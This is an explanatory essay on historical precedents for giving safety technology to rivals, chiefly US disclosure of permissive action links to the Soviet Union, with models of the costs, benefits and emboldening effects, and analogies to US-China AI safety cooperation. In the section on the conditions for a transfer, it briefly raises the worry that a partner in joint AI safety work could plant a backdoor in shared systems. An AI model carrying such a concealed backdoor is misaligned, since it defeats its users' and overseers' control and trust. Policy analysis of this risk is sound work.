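# Precedents for giving safety technology to competitors and adversaries

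## What giving a rival a safety technology involves

A safety technology is any device, method or piece of information that lowers the chance of an accident or of unauthorized use. Examples include seat belts, coded locks on nuclear weapons, and messages warning a satellite operator that another object will soon pass dangerously close. Nuclear specialists distinguish "safety", which concerns accidents, from "security", which concerns theft and unauthorized use. States and firms develop safety technologies mainly to protect themselves, but they occasionally pass them to a competitor or an adversary.

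A state can gain from its rival's safety while opposing that rival in almost everything else. A warhead that goes off by mistake could start a war with a country that had no part in the mistake, and a wrecked satellite scatters fragments through orbits that everyone uses. Even so, some governments have given rivals safety technology freely, and others have withheld it when both sides stood to benefit. Some recipients suspected a trick, or accepted the technology and then did not use it.

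Giving a rival a safety technology fits the broad definition of arms control used by the Cold War strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for (quoted in McDonnell 2023). *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of three early US-Soviet negotiations, found that rivals cooperate on nuclear risk more readily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. In those negotiations each side accepted some limit, whereas the giver of a safety technology may ask for no promise in return. It then has less to fear from a broken promise, but it cannot take back what the recipient learns.

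### Giving, leaking, stealing and selling

The giver is the state or firm that shares a safety technology. The recipient is the rival, or the partner of uncertain loyalty, meant to use it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why rivals work together on strategic technology. They may face a danger that neither can manage alone, want to know more about what the other is doing, or need to share a large cost, such as that of the International Space Station. In giving, by contrast, the leader in a technology shares it on its own initiative because doing so serves its interest and the technology is simple enough to share.

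Technology also reaches rivals without anyone deciding to give it to them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American wartime atomic bomb project, passed documents to the Soviet Union through espionage. The United States did not choose what he passed on or who received it, and it sent nobody to explain the documents. Technology can also leak without theft, as when a published paper reveals more than its writers intended. In a sale, the seller is motivated by the price and need not care whether the buyer becomes safer. Helping an ally is closer to giving a rival a safety technology, but a giver usually wants its ally to be strong, so it does little harm if a little military capability is transferred along with the help. With a rival, the giver has the more awkward aim of making it safer without making it stronger.

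Not every deliberate gift counts as giving a safety technology. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis repeats news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints for a nuclear bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. If the reports are right, China gave Pakistan the means to build a weapon rather than a way to keep one safe.

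### Five forms of transfer

How much a giver reveals depends on what it shares, and it reveals least when it shares only a safety system's output. A satellite operator who receives a collision warning learns when and how closely two objects will pass, and can move the satellite. The operator learns very little about the radars and software behind the warning, beyond a hint of how well the sender can track objects. The drawback is that the operator is protected only as long as the sender keeps providing warnings.

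The giver can instead disclose only that a device exists and roughly how it works. American officials did this when they told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Even without drawings, such a disclosure can help the recipient a good deal. Dennis points out that anyone who tries to build an atomic bomb today knows it can be done, an advantage the first builders lacked. Someone trying to build a lock for a weapon benefits in the same way from knowing that one exists.

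Guidance on the recipient's own design reveals more. Suppose a country's engineers describe a safety switch planned for their own weapon, and a foreign expert answers only that one of their approaches won't work. Specialists call this negative guidance. The expert hands over no design, but each answer rules something out, and the engineers could infer quite a lot from enough answers.

The giver can share the full design, which describes the dimensions, materials and working principle in enough detail for the recipient to build a copy. Patents are a common example, and Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt. The last option is to supply the finished device, such as a radiation detector installed at the gate of a rival's storage site. The recipient can use the device and also take it apart to study parts and workmanship that no drawing would show.

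This order is only rough. A sealed box that destroys its contents when opened may reveal less than a good set of drawings. The more revealing form is also not always the more useful one. A recipient can use a warning or a finished detector the day it arrives, but may need years of engineering to make use of a general idea.

### Tacit knowledge

A full design is often not enough for a competent engineer to build the thing, because the original builders never wrote down part of what they knew. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, describes the distinction that Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two scholars of technology, draw between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store, copy and send it as a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. The chemist Michael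 Polanyi, who introduced the concept, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge passes mostly between people who work together.

Dennis collects examples in which written information was of limited help in reproducing a technology. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked on the original. Soviet weapon builders had Fuchs's documents but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, because they had to create a nuclear industry and work out American practices for themselves. The blueprints that Pakistan reportedly received seem to have done little to speed up its bomb.

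The example closest to a controlled comparison comes from inside the United States. The government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its designers could read everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests still fizzled, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. However, the Livermore designers were also trying out new materials and unfamiliar designs, which might have failed in experienced hands too. Dennis argues that missing know-how makes a weapons program slower and more expensive, with more failures early on, but he does not claim that it stops the program.

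He is interested in the spread of weapons, where that delay is welcome. Someone giving away safety technology wants the recipient to succeed, so the same delay is a nuisance.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied American decisions to share or withhold nuclear safety technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), explains the point with two car safety features, seat belts and automatic emergency braking. A carmaker that has never made a seat belt can learn most of what it needs from a drawing or by taking apart a competitor's car. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect that the car is about to hit a vehicle or pedestrian in front, and brakes if the driver has not. The standard written by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, to brake by themselves at up to 90 when such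 a crash is imminent, and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

A carmaker that received a one-page description of an automatic braking system would know exactly what it does but would still have to do nearly all the work of building it. Its engineers would need to choose sensors, get the software to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, and decide how often they could tolerate the car braking hard for no reason. Engineers who have already built such a system remember which choices went wrong, and the quickest way for them to pass that on is to work alongside the new team for a while.

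Working side by side is the difficult part for rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes Ding's finding from the nuclear cases that the more complex safeguards require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information to the other. An engineer who explains why a safeguard failed in testing may have to describe the weapon that contains it.

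A safety technology that is hard to give away in one decade can be fairly easy to give away in the next, because tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA that at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands." Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to run it. Emergency braking may also have become somewhat easier to transfer, since NHTSA noted when it issued the standard that most new vehicles already had the feature.

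### Six conditions

Whatever its form, a transfer between rivals has to meet six conditions before it makes anyone safer:

- a motive: the giver must expect to be better off with a safer rival, after counting what the gift might cost;
- separability, which is the degree to which the giver can hand over the safety feature without also handing over capability or secrets;
- legal permission, since secrecy laws and export controls may forbid what officials would like to share;
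- a channel, meaning people or institutions on both sides who are in contact and can carry the knowledge across, including the part that will not fit in a document;
- the recipient's trust that the technology works as described and hides nothing;
- adoption: the recipient has to install the technology, pay for its upkeep and actually use it.

Willingness to share, legal authority and use by the recipient cannot substitute for one another. A president who wants to share a design still needs a law that allows it, and a rival may never use a technology it was legally given.

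The hardest condition to meet depends on the form of the transfer. A collision warning raises few problems of separability, but a satellite operator has to believe a rival's numbers before using fuel to act on them. With a finished device, the recipient doesn't have to learn to build it, but trust becomes the main difficulty because an adversary's equipment could contain a listening device or a hidden way to switch it off. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar worry about joint work on AI safety, in which one partner could insert a backdoor (a concealed means of access) into systems that both use.

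### Why AI policy writers turned to these cases

Hatz reviewed 43 works, including Ding's, that draw lessons for AI governance from the history of nuclear technology. Most cover topics such as arms races, treaties and inspection agencies. A smaller group deals with shared safety technology and starts from a situation much like the nuclear one. The United States and China build the most advanced AI systems, each treats the other as its main competitor, and a serious accident in either country might affect others.

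Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington has an interest in Beijing's AI safety even if it doesn't trust Beijing, because a cyber incident that begins with one country's AI could spread through software that both depend on. They add that firms hesitate to report failures because doing so helps everyone else, while the reporting company bears the burden alone and may show attackers where to aim. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan offers rough numbers for a technique worth sharing. He writes that if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, it is probably one that "we would want even our adversaries to adopt."

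RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes the PAL case as a precedent for keeping a competitor safer for one's own sake. But it cautions that many methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable, and suggests that the two governments may do better to stick to topics such as risk management and incident reporting. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised the US government on the military side of the question. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021) urges the United States to build autonomous weapons that unauthorized people cannot use or reprogram. Ding reports that the commission also raised the idea of sharing such features with Russia and China. His own study considers how feasible a "permissive action link for AI" would be.

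Critics of the nuclear analogy can point to several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single class of weapon, private companies do much of the research, an AI system is far harder to detect than a missile silo, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they count more against copying nuclear policy than against studying it. She thinks it would be useful to learn that a method of sharing worked for warheads but would fail for software.

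## Permissive action links and their disclosure to the Soviet Union

A PAL interrupts the circuits that arm a nuclear weapon. It is a security device, and other mechanisms keep a bomb from going off in a fire or a plane crash. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls such locks "supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear weapons, meaning that control still depends mainly on guards, custody rules and orders. The code that opens the lock is separate from the order to fire. The codes that American presidents carry verify their identity and do not unlock the weapons.

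### Weapons on allied runways

The United States built PALs because it had lost practical control of some of its nuclear weapons. By 1960 it had placed weapons at bases in several NATO countries, many of them for allied forces to use in a war. The Atomic Energy Act required the weapons to stay in American custody. In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, toured the bases to see how custody worked in practice.

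The details of what the committee saw are unclear, but one story from a German airfield is well known. An aircraft stood on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

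Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called the arrangement "just a token custody" at a closed hearing in September 1962 (*Executive Session*, 1962). He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with shaky governments, and about what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers would seize the weapons on their base. Such a revolt was plausible. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in 1961, the French government reportedly set off a nuclear test device there so that the rebels could not seize it.

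According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified government documents, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put locks on them. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what the engineers could supply quickly. Wiesner's reply of 29 May 1962 is attached to the order that followed, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

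Wiesner set out four things that a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

- stop a lone psychotic from using a weapon;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or in battle;
- make a weapon useless to a foreign power or an organized group that had taken it by force.

He wrote that existing precautions already partly achieved the first. Nobody could fully achieve the last until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

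Wiesner thought the available equipment was imperfect but good enough to start with. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Some older bombs could not easily take one, so they would get an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the plug that armed the weapon. For those bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, troops would keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents. He had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon so small that any lock was hard to fit.

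On 6 June Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which called for locks on every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, and Wiesner estimated that the work would be finished in August 1964. The following March a National Security Council memorandum, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), gave the program priority over almost everything else.

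### Military resistance

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they cared more about readiness. The locks were first called "prescribed action links", but the laboratories changed "prescribed" to "permissive" because the new word sounded less restrictive.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee that he accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but did not want them on weapons that only Americans handled. He feared that a nuclear explosion would destroy the headquarters holding the codes, or cut its communications, and leave American troops with weapons they couldn't fire. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said, by a device that the government had rushed into service. Holifield had some sympathy. His committee had wanted locks for allied bases and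 had not expected Kennedy to include weapons on American ships. He recalled one base that depended on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

Wiesner had tried to answer this objection in advance. He pointed out that the government could decide who held the number and, in an emergency, could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock.

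Commanders eventually accepted the locks because they offered a military advantage. Commanders could scatter locked weapons in a crisis, so that an enemy could not easily destroy or capture them all, and still control their use. Even then the locks spread slowly. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey), the US defense secretary learned that many of the short-range weapons in the region had no PALs, and fitting the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, said that the unlock code for missiles in American silos was set to eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denies this.

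The United States took about 14 years to finish installing permissive action links, even though it had invented them, paid for them and made them a top national priority. That timeline is useful for judging how quickly a rival might have installed them after hearing about them second-hand.

### From four digits to twelve

The first electromechanical model, Category A, went on missiles such as the Pershing. To unlock a warhead, a crew plugged a portable box into it and entered a four-digit number. Category B was a similar lock for bombs that an aircraft's crew could open from the cockpit.

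A four-digit lock has only 10,000 possible codes, so someone with enough time could try them all. A skilled technician might also bypass the lock. Designers considered bypassing the greater danger from the beginning, and they soon moved the locks deep inside the weapon. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked.

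The later models follow that principle. Category D takes a six-digit code and Category F a twelve-digit one. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until it is returned to the factory and reassembled. One weapons designer compared bypassing a modern PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Category D also accepts several different codes, so that one message can unlock a group of weapons, while other codes work only for training.

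The name PAL covers two different technologies. A Category A lock needed a good idea and some ordinary engineering, while a Category F weapon needed years of laboratory work on protective barriers and on ways for a weapon to disable itself. The details of Category F are still secret. In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about the first kind. It could hardly have described the second, which American scientists were still trying to get to work.

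### How Moscow heard about the locks

The United States disclosed the existence of PALs mostly by discussing them publicly. In 1961, while the first locks were still in development, *The Saturday Evening Post*, a weekly magazine with millions of readers, ran an article about them. Soviet embassy staff could have read it, but the article did not commit the American government to anything, and suspicious officials in Moscow could have taken it for propaganda.

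An official account followed in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about the locks at the International Arms Control Symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The symposium was academic but had some political weight. Senator Hubert Humphrey's *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament* (1962) was presented at its last general session, on 20 December. A speech let the Pentagon officially endorse the idea without opening a negotiation or waiting for a Soviet reply.

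In 1963 the US government also used less public channels. It briefed American academics before that year's Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. The academics could explain the purpose of the locks to Soviet colleagues and answer questions without anyone having to treat the conversation as an official offer. The subject also came up that year at a meeting in Chicago with Soviet officials, who were closer to the people who could act on the information.

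The Soviets learned that the Americans were putting coded locks on nuclear weapons, roughly what the locks did, and that the U.S. government thought they were worth the effort. The United States did not give them a lock or a blueprint at any of these stages. The strategist Thomas Schelling remarked on how simple the idea was. American wiring diagrams would have been of little help to Soviet engineers, whose locks had to fit different weapons.

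The idea's simplicity also made disclosing it low-risk. Knowing that a weapon needs a code does not help anyone unlock it, and the idea would not have made Soviet warheads more powerful or more accurate.

### The argument in Washington

Officials still disagreed about whether to tell Moscow about PALs. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, two months before McNaughton's speech, had made the danger of unauthorized use seem much more real. The Americans had fitted some PALs by then, but not to their Jupiter missiles in Turkey, where Turkish forces controlled the missiles and Americans held the warheads. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. Kennedy had no such remedy for a Soviet officer who acted alone, and a lock on the Soviet weapon was one of the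 few things that might help.

Opponents answered that locks might make the Soviet force more dangerous in a crisis. If Soviet leaders feared losing control of their weapons, they would hesitate to put them on full alert. Once they trusted the locks, they might raise the alert level more readily, and American forces would face more weapons ready to fire at short notice.

Later research on Soviet practice suggests that this objection deserved to be taken seriously. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a system that relied on keeping warheads apart from their delivery vehicles, in the custody of a separate directorate of the defense ministry. Early Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. This separation provided much of the protection that a PAL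 does, so a Soviet leader with reliable locks would have had less reason to insist on keeping warheads apart. American commanders had come to like PALs because the locks let them move weapons out of storage in a crisis.

But in the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to put missiles in silos with their warheads attached, and handed the armed missiles over to their crews. Podvig attributes this to new missiles that could stay ready for launch, and does not mention locks as a reason. If this would have happened anyway, a Soviet force with locks was clearly better for the United States than one without them. Opponents of sharing locks in 1962 could not have foreseen the change, and they were right that a lock can change how its owner behaves.

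The other worry was that voters who had just lived through the missile crisis might object to their government helping the Soviet Union safeguard its nuclear weapons. That was a reason to keep the help small. A general description in a speech was easier to defend than a shipment of equipment would have been, and because the speech was public, no newspaper could expose it as a secret deal.

### Proposals to share more

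The United States reportedly went further in 1971 and offered the Soviets details of PAL designs, but they weren't interested. In 1987, the political scientist Dan Caldwell proposed in the journal *Survival* that the United States share more of the technology. He returned to the proposal with the physicist Peter Zimmerman in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War with Permissive Action Links* (1989).

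By then the United States had more to share, but sharing it was riskier. The best American locks depended on the barrier around the weapon and on the way the weapon disabled itself. A terrorist group that stole an American bomb might gain a great deal from knowing how to defeat those protections, while a government with thousands of its own warheads would gain little. Sharing the design therefore required trusting the Soviet Union to keep it secret from everyone else, which had hardly mattered when the United States shared only the idea of a lock.

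### Did the Soviet Union fit locks?

Some Western writers have concluded that the Soviets had similar locks by the late 1960s. They rely partly on an article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces from 1972 to 1985, and partly on research by Stephen Meyer, an American political scientist who studied how the Soviet Union ran its nuclear forces. Both sources are useful but inconclusive, because Tolubko had good reason to assure readers that his missiles were under firm control, and Meyer was studying a very secretive system from the outside.

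Podvig's account points to a later date. He writes that when the Soviet military first took charge of nuclear weapons, it controlled them through the normal chain of command. Units compared the codes in an order with codes the General Staff had given them in advance. An officer could use these codes to confirm that an order was genuine, but they did not physically stop him from acting without one. Blocking devices similar to PALs came only "much later", though Podvig gives no year. He adds that throughout the 1960s Soviet planners paid little attention to how they would command their long-range forces in a war, which suggests they were in no hurry to install locks.

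The evidence is much firmer for the end of the Cold War. In September 1991, a month after hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that, according to Blair and another specialist, all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership. The report also shows that such locks don't help if the wrong people become the leadership, which was the danger during the coup. According to Blair, three senior commanders agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters, and he found it unsettling that so much had depended on them.

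Not everyone accepts that the Soviets had PALs at all. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, writes in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that they never had them and relied on people watching other people. But Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the deployment to Cuba, implies in his own book that they had technical controls of some kind.

Part of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a PAL. In the system that Podvig describes, which Soviet designers began to develop in the late 1960s, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The national leadership first has to send a preliminary command that switches on the channels for it. This is a technical barrier to unauthorized use, but it sits in the launch system, whereas a PAL sits in the weapon. Two writers could therefore describe the same equipment and disagree about whether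 the Soviets had PALs. A block on the launch system also would not stop a thief from using a stolen warhead. The 1991 report covers only long-range weapons, and leaves out the shells and short-range missiles that would have been easiest to steal.

It seems fairly safe to say that the Soviet Union had coded locks on its long-range forces by 1991, and that nobody has firmly established when it first installed them. It is even harder to establish whether the American disclosure played any part. Showing that it did would take something like a memorandum or a designer's memoir in which a Soviet official hears about the American lock and asks for one, and the published accounts contain nothing of the kind. Podvig calls the Soviet record of nuclear incidents fragmentary and says it comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also notes that Moscow never tried to explain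 the principles of its nuclear command system to the United States, and doubts that Washington would have believed the explanation.

The Soviets also had their own reasons to want such controls. Once armed missiles sat in silos with their crews, distance no longer protected against unauthorized launch, and another safeguard was needed. The designers of the new command system aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers with that target would very likely have thought of a coded lock whether or not they had heard about McNaughton's speech. The idea was easy to pass on because it was simple, as Schelling noticed, but its simplicity also makes it hard to tell whether the Soviets needed to be told.

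## What the giver gains and what it risks

Telling the Soviet Union about PALs was a fairly easy decision, since a general description gave away little and the Soviets already had a large nuclear force. A government has more to weigh when it considers sending equipment or detailed designs, or when the recipient has just built its first bomb.

### The giver's calculation

A transfer is worthwhile for the giver if the harm it expects to avoid is greater than everything it expects to lose. For a nuclear safeguard, a simple version of this condition is:

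u × r × p × H > S + E + B + D

The left side is the expected benefit:

- p is the chance of an accident or unauthorized use over some period, such as ten years, if the giver does nothing;
- H is the harm that such an event would do to the giver;
- r is the share of the risk that the technology removes, provided the recipient otherwise behaves as before;
- u is the chance that the recipient installs the technology and uses it.

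The right side is the expected cost:

- S is the cost of secrets that leak to the recipient, or through it to somebody else;
- E is the cost of encouraging other countries to build nuclear weapons;
- B is the cost of bolder behavior by the recipient;
- D is the domestic political cost of helping a rival.

The inequality leaves out the price of the equipment, which is tiny next to the harm from a nuclear explosion.

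Nobody knows the true values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance over ten years of an accident that would cost the giver $500 billion. A lock would remove 60 percent of that risk if used, and there is a 50 percent chance that the recipient would use it. The giver can then expect to avoid $1.5 billion of harm, and should share the lock if it estimates that the four costs total less than that.

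The giver benefits only if the recipient uses the technology, but it may lose secrets and political support even if the recipient doesn't. The officials who approve the transfer also bear the political risk, and they will get no credit for accidents it prevents. They may therefore refuse a transfer that would be good for their country.

Fear of leaking secrets has affected real decisions. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, quotes press reports on the Bush administration's debate about offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) after the attacks of September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts favored an offer because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Other officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks.

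How much a transfer encourages other countries to build a bomb depends on who receives it. Telling Moscow about a lock was very unlikely to make another government start a bomb program. But if Washington helped a country that had just built a bomb in defiance of American pressure, others might conclude that the United States would object for a few years and then help them too. Help might prevent a disaster in the new nuclear state, but it might also weaken the effort to keep other states from following, a dilemma that the Harvard security scholar Steven Miller examined in a 1993 essay, "Assistance to Newly Proliferating Nations".

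Two years later, a group of American military officers asked in *Safety, Security, and Stability* (Collins, Durham-Ruiz et al., 1995) whether it would be hypocritical to campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons while helping countries that had acquired them. They thought the alternatives were worse, since a new nuclear state might have a catastrophic accident or lose a weapon to terrorists. They also expected the United States to gain influence over the recipient and intelligence about its arsenal. Those gains would belong on the left side of the inequality, but a recipient that notices the intelligence gathering may well refuse the help.

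### Feaver and Niou's model

Assistance also has to be better than a government's other options. The political scientists Feaver and Niou (1996) compared it with two alternatives in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*. They first noted that when governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by denying countries critical materials, those that build a bomb anyway are more likely to end up with unsafe arsenals.

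Their model has two players, the United States and a country seeking nuclear weapons, called the proliferator. The proliferator decides how far to go with its program. The United States can condemn the program and hope to persuade the country to give it up, attack before the country has a usable force, or accept that it has failed to prevent proliferation and help make the weapons safe.

The best choice depends on three factors:

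- American preferences: a purist puts preventing proliferation first, while a pragmatist will give up some of that goal for safer arsenals.
- The proliferator's type: it may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- The phase of the program: the proliferator may not have built a weapon yet, may have built one without deploying it, may be in the middle of deploying its weapons, or may have finished.

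Assistance looks best to a pragmatic government when the recipient is a large or friendly state that has already deployed nuclear weapons. Before a country has a weapon, condemnation may still work and there is nothing to make safer. Once it has deployed its weapons, it is unlikely to give them up, and attacking it could bring nuclear retaliation, so making the weapons safer may be the most useful option left. A large arsenal is also harder to destroy in one attack, and a friendly country is less likely to use what it learns against the giver.

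The proliferator's appetite for risk is harder to interpret. A reckless government's weapons need safeguards most, but such a government may also be the quickest to take new risks once it has those safeguards.

Feaver and Niou separately consider a small enemy of the United States, with North Korea as their example. They model this case as a signaling game, in which a player has to judge what kind of opponent it faces from the opponent's moves. North Korea would most like the United States never to attack, whether the American government is tough or mild. The United States would most like North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever kind of government North Korea has.

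In this game, offering safety assistance before North Korea deploys its weapons could encourage it to deploy them, although the same assistance would be sensible afterward. North Korea could reasonably infer from the offer that Washington had accepted its weapons and was unlikely to attack, which would make deployment less dangerous for Pyongyang. Even the expectation of an offer might have this effect.

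### The emboldening effect

The harm from bolder behavior, B, is the hardest to estimate. A better-protected party may take more risks, which can cancel part or all of the safety gain. Americans who opposed telling Moscow about PALs worried that Soviet leaders would put their forces on alert more readily once they trusted the locks.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied a similar argument to new nuclear states in *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate with Kenneth Waltz, who expected the spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely. Sagan favored sharing technology that improves the safety and security of weapons without making them readier for use. But he thought a broad program of help could backfire if it convinced new nuclear states that they could safely copy the Cold War superpowers and keep large arsenals on high alert.

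An example shows when the effect would outweigh the benefit. Suppose a country puts its weapons on alert for 20 days a year, and each of those days carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of unauthorized use. The risk for the year is about 20 in 100,000. A lock that cuts the daily risk by 60 percent lowers this to 8 in 100,000. If the country trusts the lock enough to keep its weapons on alert for 50 days, the risk is back at 20 in 100,000. At 100 days it is 40 in 100,000, twice what it was without the lock.

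In general, if a lock cuts the risk per day on alert by a share r, total risk rises once the number of alert days is multiplied by more than 1/(1 − r). This break-even factor is 1.25 for a 20 percent cut, 2.5 for a 60 percent cut and 10 for a 90 percent cut. With a very good lock, the owner could therefore become much bolder about going on alert before total risk rose.

The share r has to be measured against the whole danger, including accidents, which a PAL does little to prevent. If unauthorized use accounts for half of the danger on an alert day, a lock that cuts the danger of unauthorized use by 60 percent cuts the total by only 30 percent. The break-even factor then falls from 2.5 to about 1.4.

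The result also depends on how many days a year the weapons are already on alert. A missile that is on alert all year cannot spend any more days on alert, although its owner could put other weapons on alert. A country that normally keeps its weapons in storage can pass the break-even point much more easily. If it went from 2 alert days a year to 20, a 60 percent cut in daily risk would still leave it with four times its original risk. The emboldening effect is therefore a stronger objection to helping a new nuclear state with a few stored bombs than to helping an established rival with armed missiles in silos.

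### Weapons in pieces

Feaver has argued that disassembled weapons may be safer than assembled weapons with locks. If a country stores the nuclear core in one building and the rest of the bomb in another, a rebellious officer has to get into both and assemble the weapon. Dropping one of the parts also can't cause a nuclear explosion. If the country had locks, its leaders could decide that it was safe to keep the weapons assembled, and their forces would then have complete bombs to guard and move.

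The same argument counted against offering PALs to Pakistan, which reportedly kept its weapons disassembled. With locks, Pakistan might have felt able to assemble its weapons and hand them to military units in peacetime. That would have put them closer to the officers and militants who worried Washington. A lock also does not stop a thief from dismantling a stolen bomb for its uranium or plutonium.

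Supporters of sharing reply that separate storage would protect Pakistan's weapons least in a crisis, when the danger is greatest, because soldiers would assemble them then anyway. The soldiers would be working in a hurry, perhaps while expecting an Indian attack, and the bombs would have no modern locks.

Locks could lower or raise the total risk, depending on how many extra days they lead a country to keep its weapons assembled and how dangerous crisis days are compared with ordinary ones. Suppose a country will assemble its weapons for ten days of crisis each year, with or without locks, and each crisis day is 20 times as dangerous as an ordinary day with assembled weapons. The ten crisis days then carry as much risk as 200 ordinary ones. If a lock cuts each day's risk by 60 percent, the country could keep its weapons assembled for another 300 ordinary days before the added risk cancelled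 the benefit. If crisis days were no more dangerous than ordinary ones, 15 extra days would cancel it.

A country may not have to choose between code locks and separate storage. Collins and colleagues list both codes that enable a weapon and the storage of warheads apart from their delivery vehicles among the safeguards for new nuclear states. But a giver cannot easily make the recipient keep using both, especially once the locks are installed. It has more control over the kind of help it offers. Better vaults and guards, the sort of help Pakistan mostly received, make storage safer without giving a country a new reason to take its weapons out.

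### Evidence from the roads

There have been no accidental nuclear explosions, so nobody can measure the emboldening effect in nuclear forces by counting them. Economists have instead studied the effect in drivers, using data on the tens of thousands of traffic deaths each year.

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without such equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman tested this in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975). He used national figures from before the rules to estimate how deaths varied with income, alcohol consumption, speed and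 other factors. He then projected deaths for the following years and compared the projection with the actual number.

Peltzman was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). His national figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died. He explained that drivers have a demand for risk, and use some of their added protection to drive faster or less carefully.

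Other researchers soon disputed this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the equipment's benefits far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

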